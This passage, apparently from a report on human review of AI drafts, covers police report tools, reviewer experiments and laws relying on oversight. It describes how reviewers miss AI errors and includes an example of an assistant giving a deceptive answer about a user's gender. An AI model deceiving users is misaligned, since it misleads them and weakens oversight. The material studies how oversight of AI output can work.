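Invented citations are also unusually easy to prove, because the cases don't appear in any court's records. It's much harder to prove that a brief misdescribes a real case, because its author can call the description an interpretation. The lawyer in the Delaware fees dispute made a similar defense when he insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. Omissions, such as a missing precedent that would have won the case, are harder still to prove. Hicks lists arguments that subtly hurt the client among AI's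 legal mistakes, and a client may never learn of them. The public cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors reviewers miss most often.

The failure rate can be partly estimated for scientific papers, because anyone can check a whole literature for references that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The 111 million include references from before AI writing tools were common, so the rate for 2025 must be higher than one in 750. Moderators of preprint sites and scientific journals stopped only a fraction of the invented references.

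The audit is far better evidence than a list of scandals because it doesn't depend on somebody complaining. It also covers two rounds of review, since the authors approved each paper before any moderator or editor saw it. But it only examines submitted papers, so it misses errors that authors removed before submitting. If an author's AI tool invented ten references and the author deleted nine, the audit would find one.

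### Police reports and the officer's memory

An opponent in a lawsuit can look up every case that a brief cites, but a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and the person who reviews an AI draft of it may be the only officer who was there.

Axon, the main American supplier of police body cameras, makes a product called Draft One. Stanley (2024) describes how it works in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. The officer selects a recording, software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person account in the usual police report format. The draft contains gaps that the officer must fill in or delete. Departments can also have the software add absurd sentences to test whether officers are reading the draft, though Axon's chief executive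 said in 2024 that most didn't want this. The officer edits the text and signs a statement that they have reviewed it and that it matches their recollection.

The draft is based only on the recording's audio. If a man says "I'll get it" and reaches into his jacket, the transcript includes his words but not the movement. The officer can check the words against the recording, and Axon's *Draft One*, a 2025 product sheet, describes a screen that shows the draft, transcript and video together. But listening to a 30-minute encounter takes 30 minutes, and the product is sold as a way to save time. The officer's memory is the only independent source for what the officer saw outside the camera's view, or whether the man seemed frightened or hostile.

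Stanley is concerned that the draft may change the officer's memory of the incident. People's recollections shift when they receive new information about an event, which is why the ACLU wants officers to give their account before they watch any video. An officer who reads a fluent draft first may come to remember the incident that way, find that the draft matches their memory, and sign it in good faith. The court would then have the recording and a summary of it, but not the officer's independent recollection.

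This is the anchoring problem again, except that a doctor misled by a draft can still go back to the chart. The concern rests on general knowledge about memory. Stanley cites no experiment that measured what officers remember after reading a Draft One report, so the size of the effect is unknown. He suggests that officers instead record their own spoken account, which software could then transcribe and tidy up. Axon's product sheet now lists a similar feature, which lets officers narrate what happened and can use the narration with or without the transcript. An officer who did this before reading any draft would preserve much more of their own account, but the sheet presents narration as a way to add detail and doesn't require it.

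An investigation by the digital rights group EFF found that outsiders couldn't check how well officers review the police reports that Draft One writes for them. The tool didn't save any version of a draft, so the draft was gone once the officer had copied the text into the report and closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. A police chief therefore couldn't count officers' edits, as hospitals can, although hospitals learn little about faults from those counts.

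Axon deliberately chose not to store the original draft. A product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the product to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The comparison is flawed because the software, not the officer, writes the first version. EFF argues that a Draft One report has two authors, and that if it contains a falsehood, nobody can tell which of them introduced it. An officer could lie and blame the software, or be unable to prove that a real software error wasn't their own.

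A signature was not always evidence of review either. Axon told a Colorado police department about a bug that had at least three times let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. Some departments also couldn't say which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could, because it required a disclosure at the end of each report. A search for the product's name found more than 3,000 reports written in about four months.

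Axon's 2025 product sheet lists reports that show departments how many drafts each officer generates and submits, which would help with that last problem. None of the listed features saves the draft itself. Since January 2026, police in California have had to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. An auditor there could compare the draft and the signed report with the recording and count how many errors officers removed and how many they left in, as researchers did with doctors' dictated notes.

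## Trials of ways to make reviewers catch more

An auditor who compares a signed police report with its AI draft finds mistakes only after they have entered the record. Researchers have also tried to help reviewers catch faults before they sign, by making them put more effort into each decision, giving them AI help, marking the doubtful parts of a text, and telling them more about the tool. In most of these trials the researchers knew which texts were faulty, so they could count both the faulty texts reviewers caught and the sound ones they wrongly rejected.

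### Writing down a reason

The clearest success comes from *Think Before You Accept*, an experiment with students in an American data science course. The students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. Of the flawed suggestions, one offered a made-up or misused theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one contained a wrong interpretation of a possible result, and one put the main hypothesis after lengthy background.

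One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each AI suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. A note on the screen warned both groups that AI content can include mistakes. Students who gave reasons rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 35% for the others. They didn't reject more of the sound suggestions. They accepted 86% of those, compared with 81% for the others, a difference that could be chance.

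A third group of 62 students first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, much as users of commercial tools do. In this group 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately, so having to make separate decisions seems to do very little by itself. Among students who wrote reasons, 16% accepted everything, though the drop from 31% narrowly missed statistical significance.

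Many of the reasons students gave had no substance. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary".

Students could also make the right decision for a bad reason. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it. Just 14 mentioned that it might be false, because they had tried to look it up, it clashed with what they knew about learning, or they weren't sure and wanted to check. All of these count as catches in the experiment, but a student who rejects a false theory only because it doesn't support their argument might well accept one that does.

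The experiment can't show whether the reasons themselves made the difference, because writing them took time and the request for a reason may have hinted that some suggestions should be doubted. Suspicion alone would probably have led students to reject more sound suggestions too, and they didn't. The extra time is harder to rule out. The researchers propose a further test in which students write something equally long that doesn't involve judging the suggestion.

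They also worry that the method mainly helps people who already know the subject. A student who has never heard of a theory can write a sincere reason for accepting it.

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. In these extra three minutes, each student caught about one more flawed suggestion, but half of the suggestions were flawed. If only one in 100 were flawed and the catch rate rose by the same amount, each extra catch would take about two and a half hours. A clinic might spend that long to catch a wrong drug dose, but hardly to catch a flawed greeting. The students also did this only once, and a nurse who has to write 40 reasons a day may soon start giving reasons like "it's reasonable" too.

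### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If anchoring is the problem, reviewers could form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with pictures of meals. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

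Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | AI answer after a delay or extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
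| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the extra step cut the share of people who followed the AI from 64% to 48%. People with no AI still did much better on those questions, so the step undid only part of the damage. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions of the step, so the last column combines them, and the result isn't specific to deciding first.

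People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong. An employer who chooses the version staff prefer may therefore let more errors through.

Deciding first may work less well for text. Someone choosing an ingredient has to give up their own answer to take the AI's, but a writer can keep both. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about benefits and leave. For each question, they had the relevant policy document and an AI answer, and half of the AI answers were made up or unfaithful to the document. Some employees had to write their own answer to some of the questions before seeing the AI's.

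People often added the AI's text to an answer that was already correct, even when the two conflicted. Suppose an employee asks how long disability pay lasts. The reviewer correctly writes 26 weeks, then sees an AI answer of 13 weeks and pastes it underneath, adding an error to a correct reply.

Ashktorab and colleagues also tested making people read the document first and showing them in colour the parts of it that resembled the AI's answer. Together, the three methods improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm done by the faulty drafts. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

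Another approach is to ask reviewers questions about the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five workplace writing tasks. For each task, an AI produced a plan of the steps it would take and a draft. Three of the five tasks had planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

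The paper recommends the questions about assumptions. People who answered them accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was significant only against the group with what-if questions, which did worst. No version was significantly better than asking nothing. The ranking is unreliable, because a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks put the assumptions group below the group with no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

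The questions may have failed because thinking through what-ifs about a plan takes effort but doesn't tell a reviewer whether or where the draft is wrong. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, makes a related point in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026): people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but it's less obvious when to stop checking, because they don't know whether there is an error or what it would look like.

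### Help from an AI

An AI could do some of the reviewer's thinking, but it may also pass on its mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and others covered facts, culture and reasoning. These tasks resemble checking an AI's work more than editing a letter, but the researchers could separate two things that an ordinary accuracy figure combines.

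The first is how often people are right on questions the AI gets right. The second is how often they are right on questions the AI gets wrong, which matters more in a safety check because only there can a person correct the AI. If the AI gets a share *a* of questions right, then

overall accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

Help can raise one of these accuracies and lower the other while leaving the total almost unchanged.

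The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted. The figures for questions the AI got right can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

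| | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76.3% | 36.7% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 83.6% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 77.8% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89.3% | 21.8% |

Both comparisons use the same group of people without help, but Sonnet and Gemini made different mistakes. People with either kind of help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors than people without it.

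If the AI were more accurate, this loss could be invisible in overall accuracy. Suppose Sonnet were right 95% of the time and people's accuracy in each column stayed the same. Its help would then raise their overall accuracy from 74% to 80%. But of the 50 questions in every 1,000 that Sonnet got wrong, people would answer only ten correctly with its help, compared with 18 without it.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies and can't establish that assignment was random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The "AI" figures in the last two columns come from the model answering by itself, not from the advice each person saw. For questions about facts and culture, that model could search the web, while the one giving advice couldn't. The fall in corrections is large and appears with both kinds of help, so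 it is hard to dismiss, but a randomised trial might find a larger or smaller one.

When the AI's favourite answer was wrong and the list of possible answers included a correct one, people who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions about deception, and 16% on a set about which reply a user would prefer. The list should have warned them that the favourite might be mistaken. They didn't know which answer was the favourite, so either its argument must have persuaded them or they already shared the AI's mistake.

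In one case, an assistant told a user that an eating disorder was "statistically less likely" in their demographic group, which made sense only if the assistant assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three people who reviewed the exchange without help recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet's possible answers included a good argument that the message was truthful, and two of the three people who saw those answers agreed with the argument.

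The smaller questions were meant to leave the hard parts to people, but Gemini's confidence was usually too high for that to happen. Gemini filled in 96% of the answers on the culture questions, so people ended up reviewing another AI draft.

An alternative is to leave people unaided and have software choose whether to use their answer or the AI's. If the software always chose correctly between people's answers and Sonnet's, it would get 78.0% of questions right, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, because people often answered correctly when Sonnet didn't. The researchers tried 260 combinations of confidence measures, questions and answer sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone.

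Giving reviewers an AI critic has worked better. In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in another model's work. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved people's performance, but people and critic together did no better than the critic alone. If that held for letters, a clinic would get much of the benefit by running the critic as an automatic filter, though someone would still have to judge its objections.

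A critic may do less harm than an adviser, because a mistaken adviser gives the reviewer a reason to accept a fault, while a critic's mistaken objection usually leads to a false rejection or an unnecessary check. But a critic can also miss a fault, and the reviewer may take the lack of objections as approval.

A system can also supply evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues (2026) had people check facts using an AI's search results and evidence, but withheld its verdict. People then relied on the AI more appropriately than when they saw the verdict. In the clinic, this would mean showing the nurse the prescription beside the draft, without a green tick to mark them as matching.

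### Marking doubtful words

If software could mark the parts of a draft that are likely to be wrong, a reviewer could save time by checking only those. One common method uses the probability that the model assigned to each word. If the model gave the word "twice" a probability of 60%, the word gets an uncertainty score of 40% and appears in a darker colour than a word with a score of 5%.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested ways of showing uncertainty in AI answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI answer to each, and half the AI answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, a second saw a score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw coloured words. Everyone could search the web or follow links before answering.

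People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no scores. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. None of the three types of display reliably improved accuracy, perhaps partly because the questions were so hard.

The scores for each step also led people to search the web and follow links less. People seem to have treated the AI's ratings of its own reliability as a substitute for an independent source, even though the same model produced both the steps and the ratings.

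The probability a model assigns to a word isn't the probability that the word is correct. A model may split its probability between "start" and "begin", a choice that doesn't matter to the patient, and assign almost all of it to a wrong dose. If the screen colours "start" and leaves "50 mg" plain, the reviewer may check the wrong word and trust the dose more than they would without the colouring. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty scores, because real models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Their result applies to scores that a company could easily add to a product today, and better scores might help more.

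In the experiment with meals, Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants a single figure for the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and found no significant difference from showing only the explanation.

### Linking the text to its source

Links to a source should help more than uncertainty scores, because they give the reviewer something to check other than the model's estimate of its own reliability. They also make checking easier, an approach the incentive models support. But links may make a text look as if somebody has already checked it.

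*HoT* (2025) tested "highlighted chain of thought", in which a model marks the important facts in a question and then highlights where its answer uses them. In a sum about apples, for example, the reader can quickly see where the "12" in the answer came from. The 63 students in the trial had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was right. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

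Highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47. Students recognised 84.5% of right answers with highlights and 78.8% without, but only 54.8% of wrong answers with highlights and 72.2% without. The students varied so much that the small gain on right answers may well be chance, though the larger loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

The paper notes that models are usually right, and estimates that highlights would still improve accuracy over a whole set of questions. Based on its figures, that holds when fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, students using highlights would reject 147 correct answers instead of 201 and save about four hours, but they would catch 27 of the wrong answers instead of 36. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the nine extra missed errors would do, so it probably is for homework but probably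 not for prescriptions.

Highlights show that a fact appears in the question, but not that the model used it correctly. An answer can copy "12" correctly and then subtract it when it should add it. The coloured policy document in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues had a similar weakness. Its colours showed how closely each passage resembled the AI's answer, and a sentence that grants 26 weeks of leave closely resembles one that grants 13.

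Neither study tested links from each sentence of a letter to the line of the chart that supports it, which a clinic would probably want. Such links might work better, since a reviewer who opens one can compare the dose in the letter with the dose in the chart. They wouldn't help with a missing warning, because there is no sentence to link from. The highlights in *HoT* also suggest that reviewers who see a link but don't open it may trust a wrong sentence more than they would have without the link.

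### Telling writers about the AI's values

Röttger and colleagues' pop-up warnings about political distortion didn't make writers edit more. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested describing the AI itself instead. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, on topics such as a favourite festival or a request for leave, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Some first saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers based the charts on the model's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

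Without charts, AI suggestions made up 36.4% of the finished text. This share was about a fifth lower on average across the three versions of the experiment with charts, but the drop was statistically significant in only one, where the share was 23.8%. The essays in that version were also less alike and contained more personal stories. Comparing the AI's values with the writer's own made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to work best.

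The successful version also differed in when its writers answered a questionnaire about their own values. They saw the charts before writing and answered the questionnaire afterwards, while everyone else, including the people who saw no charts, answered it first. In the cleanest comparison, the share of AI text was not significantly lower among people who answered the questionnaire and then saw the charts than among people who only answered the questionnaire. The order may therefore explain part of the successful version's result.

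The study doesn't give a catch rate, because the researchers planted no faults. Most of the suggestions were neutral about the values in the charts, so writers who used less AI text may have been discarding good phrases rather than removing a slant. In a personal essay, though, having more of the writer's own words is good in itself.

People also accepted suggestions at about the same rate with or without the charts, so much of the fall in AI text may have come from people writing more themselves or deleting suggestions they had accepted. Counting only acceptances would have missed the charts' effect.

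### Planted errors in everyday work

Draft One can add absurd sentences to a police report as a simple kind of planted error. Stanley's example is a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who leaves such a sentence in evidently hasn't read the report, but most agencies didn't want to use the feature in 2024.

Another safeguard was that Draft One, by default, didn't write reports about felonies or arrests. According to Stanley, Axon executives said that departments and prosecutors were rapidly turning off such restrictions and that most agencies then using the product used it for every incident. Agencies can therefore remove this protection, even though the suspect usually has the most to lose from a false police report.

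Even a department that used the nonsense sentences would learn only whether its officers read their drafts. An officer can delete a sentence about a flying squirrel without playing the recording or remembering anything about the incident, and may then approve a sentence that says the suspect held a knife in the left hand when it was in the right. Deleting the nonsense may even make the officer feel that the report has been checked.

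A better planted error would look like a real one and need the same check to find it. In a hospital letter, for example, the software could change 5 mg to 50 mg or remove the warning about driving. Resemblance to real errors mattered in Becker and colleagues' visual searches, and Yin and colleagues' incentive scheme depends on it.

Realistic errors are riskier to plant. Missing the squirrel would leave an officer with an embarrassing report, but if a nurse misses the 50 mg, a patient could take that dose. The software would have to record every error it plants, hold the letter until the review is over, and restore the original text before releasing it. A police department might reasonably hesitate to tell a court that its software sometimes adds plausible falsehoods to reports, even if it always removes them.

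An employer could plant errors to measure how many a reviewer catches, which editing logs can't show, but the results would accumulate slowly. Suppose a clinic plants one error in every 50 letters. After 1,000 letters it has 20 results, and if the nurse caught 12 of them, her measured catch rate is 60%. With so few results, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which is too wide a range for judging one nurse. If ten broadly similar nurses each reviewed 1,000 letters and together caught 60% of the planted errors, the clinic would have 200 results, and the range for the group would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

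The clinic could then test a remedy, for example by asking half of its nurses to write a reason for every dose they approve and seeing whether they catch more planted errors than the rest. It could also tell nurses what they missed, since feedback may have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. A nurse who learns that she approved a tenfold overdose that was stopped before it reached a patient has a good reason to open the chart next time.

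## Laws and professional rules that rely on human review

A California clinic can leave the AI label off a message to a patient if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it, regardless of how many errors that person catches. None of the five rules in the table requires anyone to measure the share of errors reviewers catch, but the rules differ greatly in what counts as review and what evidence of it remains.

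| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 | AI-generated messages about a patient's health | In force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Published AI text on matters of public interest | In application since August 2026 |
| American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers' use of generative AI | Advice, issued in July 2024 |
| California's SB 524 | Police reports written with AI | In force since January 2026 |
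| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |

### Rules that lift a duty after review

Under California's AB 3030, an AI-generated letter or email about a patient's health must open with a prominent disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The full text, in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "read" or "reviewed". It sets no minimum review time, doesn't mention the patient's chart and requires no record of the review. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, listed the exemption among that summer's amendments.

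A doctor who reads a draft quickly and sends it unchanged, as many did in Biro's experiment, has arguably done enough to comply. The patient, the last person who could question a strange instruction, then isn't told that AI wrote the message. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, advises clinics to strengthen their procedures so that review doesn't become a rubber stamp.

The exemption has a reasonable case behind it, because it gives clinics a reason to have a professional read the messages, and patients might soon ignore a label that appears on every message. It also removes only the duty to disclose. The board's *Legislative Analysis* of August 2026 says physicians may use AI as a tool but must still meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a reasonably prudent physician. A doctor who approves a tenfold overdose therefore can't use AB 3030 as a defence.

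The EU's AI Act similarly exempts human-reviewed text from a disclosure rule. An organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text informing the public on a matter of public interest must say so, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule covers a newspaper's summary of a council decision and a weather service's storm warning, but not private correspondence, internal documents or a consultant's advice to a client, so it doesn't apply to most of the emails and letters that people draft with AI.

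The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines in July that explain what counts as review in far more detail than the California law does. People with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is having an editorial policy, running the text through another AI or giving it cursory approval. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. Publishers must also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find. The Commission seems less strict in one of its examples, where it accepts AI-generated safety warnings "approved by a public official" without saying what the official has to check.

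The guidelines don't bind the courts, but breaking Article 50 itself can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*.

Evidence of review is harder to find. Organisations can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission (2026) published in June. About 190 had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exception need a policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures for review, but the code says they don't have to document individual reviews. An inspector who asks whether anyone checked the facts in a particular article may therefore find only a policy and a name,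 even though the guidelines say that a policy alone isn't enough.

Even perfect records would show only that a review took place, because the guidelines describe an activity rather than a result. An editor who checks an article deliberately but looks for the wrong thing, as many of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did, can satisfy the Commission's definition and still publish an error.

### Rules that put the duty on the reviewer

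The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that US states adapt for their own lawyers. Its Formal Opinion 512 explains how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion isn't binding, because states discipline lawyers under their own versions of the rules, but it is the ABA's main statement on what a lawyer has to check.

The opinion says that relying on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all. The lawyer can first check the AI's summaries of a smaller sample against the contracts themselves and, if the summaries are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest.

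Checking a sample of the tool's contract summaries comes closer to measurement than anything in AB 3030 or Article 50(4), but it measures how often the tool errs, not how often the lawyer would notice. Even if the lawyer reads 50 contracts and finds no mistakes in the summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 bad summaries in 1,000.

The opinion is stricter about court documents. Before filing, lawyers must check the AI's analysis and citations and correct misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. The opinion is the only one of the five rules that expressly tells reviewers to look for an omission. It also lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for the time they spend checking a draft.

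California requires police officers to sign any report written wholly or partly with AI, verifying that they reviewed it and that the facts in it "are true and correct" (AGORA, *California SB 524 (AI Use by Law Enforcement)*). The report must also name the AI program and state that AI was used. This label stays on the report after a person has reviewed it, unlike the label on a patient message under AB 3030.

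The department has to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. EFF, which supported the bill, says the draft lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which the software wrote. If they also had the footage, they could count the errors the officer missed, but the law doesn't require anyone to do this and sets no penalty of its own.

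SB 524 also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. Presumably this stops lawyers from treating a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer once claimed, which would otherwise give police a reason to resist keeping drafts. But if the officer asks the software for a second version, the law requires keeping only the first. It also allows officers to read the draft before they have recorded anything from memory, so it doesn't address Stanley's worry that the draft will change what they remember.

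### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that supply *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 is unusual in naming this weakness. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

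The high-risk list includes systems used in recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It doesn't include ordinary email assistants or, in general, software that only drafts clinical notes, unless that software counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. So the only one of the five rules that addresses automation bias doesn't apply yet, and it will cover few of the drafts people review.

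Awareness is also a weak remedy. Pop-up warnings didn't make writers edit more in Röttger and colleagues' study, and doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed planted errors. The requirement to design for effective oversight is more promising, because it could cover features that change what reviewers do, such as a delay before the AI's answer appears.

A company that builds on someone else's model may not know enough about it to design such features well. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a system that scores applicants and leaves the final decision to recruiters. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that the employer may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully when the model's developer withholds technical information.

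Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, which is easier to satisfy than a requirement that they actually oversee it. A California bill, AB 1979, shifted toward the same weaker requirement while legislators were considering it in 2026. Its author, Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which biased AI advice cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%, and said that having a human in the loop was no panacea. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) from May, the April version required clinics to ensure that a professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on AI output. The July version required only that clinics take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment, which a nurse could retain even while approving 40 drafts without opening a chart.

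### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Most of the algorithms he had in mind produce scores or recommendations, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. His argument can be set out in five steps:

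1. Governments respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it.
2. This protects the public only if that person can tell when the algorithm is wrong and will correct it.
3. Research finds that people can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and get little dependable help from explanations or training.
4. The requirement therefore creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial tool.
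5. When the tool does harm, the blame falls on the person overseeing it and not on the company that built it or the agency that chose it.

Green concludes that these policies can make matters worse, because they legitimise tools without fixing them.

Green's argument depends most on its third step, which is only partly true for AI drafts. The trial in the children's emergency department and the study of dictated notes showed that people can catch some faults under some conditions. Green's argument still holds because the rules assume that review works, whatever the faults and conditions. AB 3030, for example, treats every reading by a licensed provider alike.

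The fourth step depends on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would otherwise reject the tool, the promise of oversight has led it to adopt a flawed one. If the agency would otherwise use the tool with no review, even a poor reviewer catches some errors. The step only partly applies to AB 3030, because clinics may send unreviewed AI messages if they label them. The false security comes later, when a patient receives a reviewed message that looks just like one the doctor wrote.

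The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An example would be a nurse whose hospital gives her 30 seconds to review each letter and then disciplines her for missing a wrong dose. The lawyer fined in the Delaware fees case is a poor example, since he hadn't looked at the cited cases.

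### What a named reviewer adds

Defenders of these rules can reply that people take more care when their name is on the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested something close to this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. The result supports SB 524's approach of having officers vouch for the facts more than it supports a rule that only requires confirmation that someone read the draft. But the participants knew that the researchers would see their mistakes. An officer who signs a report that nobody will compare with the footage has much less to fear. Keeping the first draft raises the chance that someone will find the error.

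A signature also helps a patient harmed by an AI-drafted letter, because it gives them a named person to start with. If nobody had signed the letter, the patient would have to work out whether the clinic, the software company or the model's developer was at fault. The signature would help in this way even if the reviewer caught no errors, so this benefit isn't evidence that review makes the letters safer.

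Naming someone as responsible doesn't have to put the blame on the most junior person. Article 50(4) lets a company hold editorial responsibility, and AB 3030 can be enforced against hospitals and clinics as well as doctors. These organisations choose the software and decide how much time staff have to check its output. Holding them responsible addresses Green's fifth step better than removing the reviewer's name would.

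### Requiring proof that review works

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a more modest proposal in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They doubt that authorities can enforce a duty to make people aware of their own bias, and they suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on current research into how people work with AI.

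If AB 3030 followed Green's idea, a clinic might have to show that its staff catch, say, 80% of planted errors before it could drop the AI label. A clinic whose staff caught 90 out of 100 would qualify, because their true rate would probably be between about 82% and 95%. A large hospital could collect 100 results quickly, but a doctor working alone who reviews 20 drafts a day, with an error planted in every fiftieth, would need 250 working days.

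Small practices could pool their results or rely on a trial run by the software's supplier, but clinics and suppliers would both have a reason to plant easy errors. Reviewers would score much better on misspelt drug names than on missing warnings. A regulator would therefore have to choose the errors itself, keep them secret and replace them as the software changed. Auditing a random sample of real messages would avoid that problem, but clinics would have to keep the AI's drafts, as California already requires its police to do.
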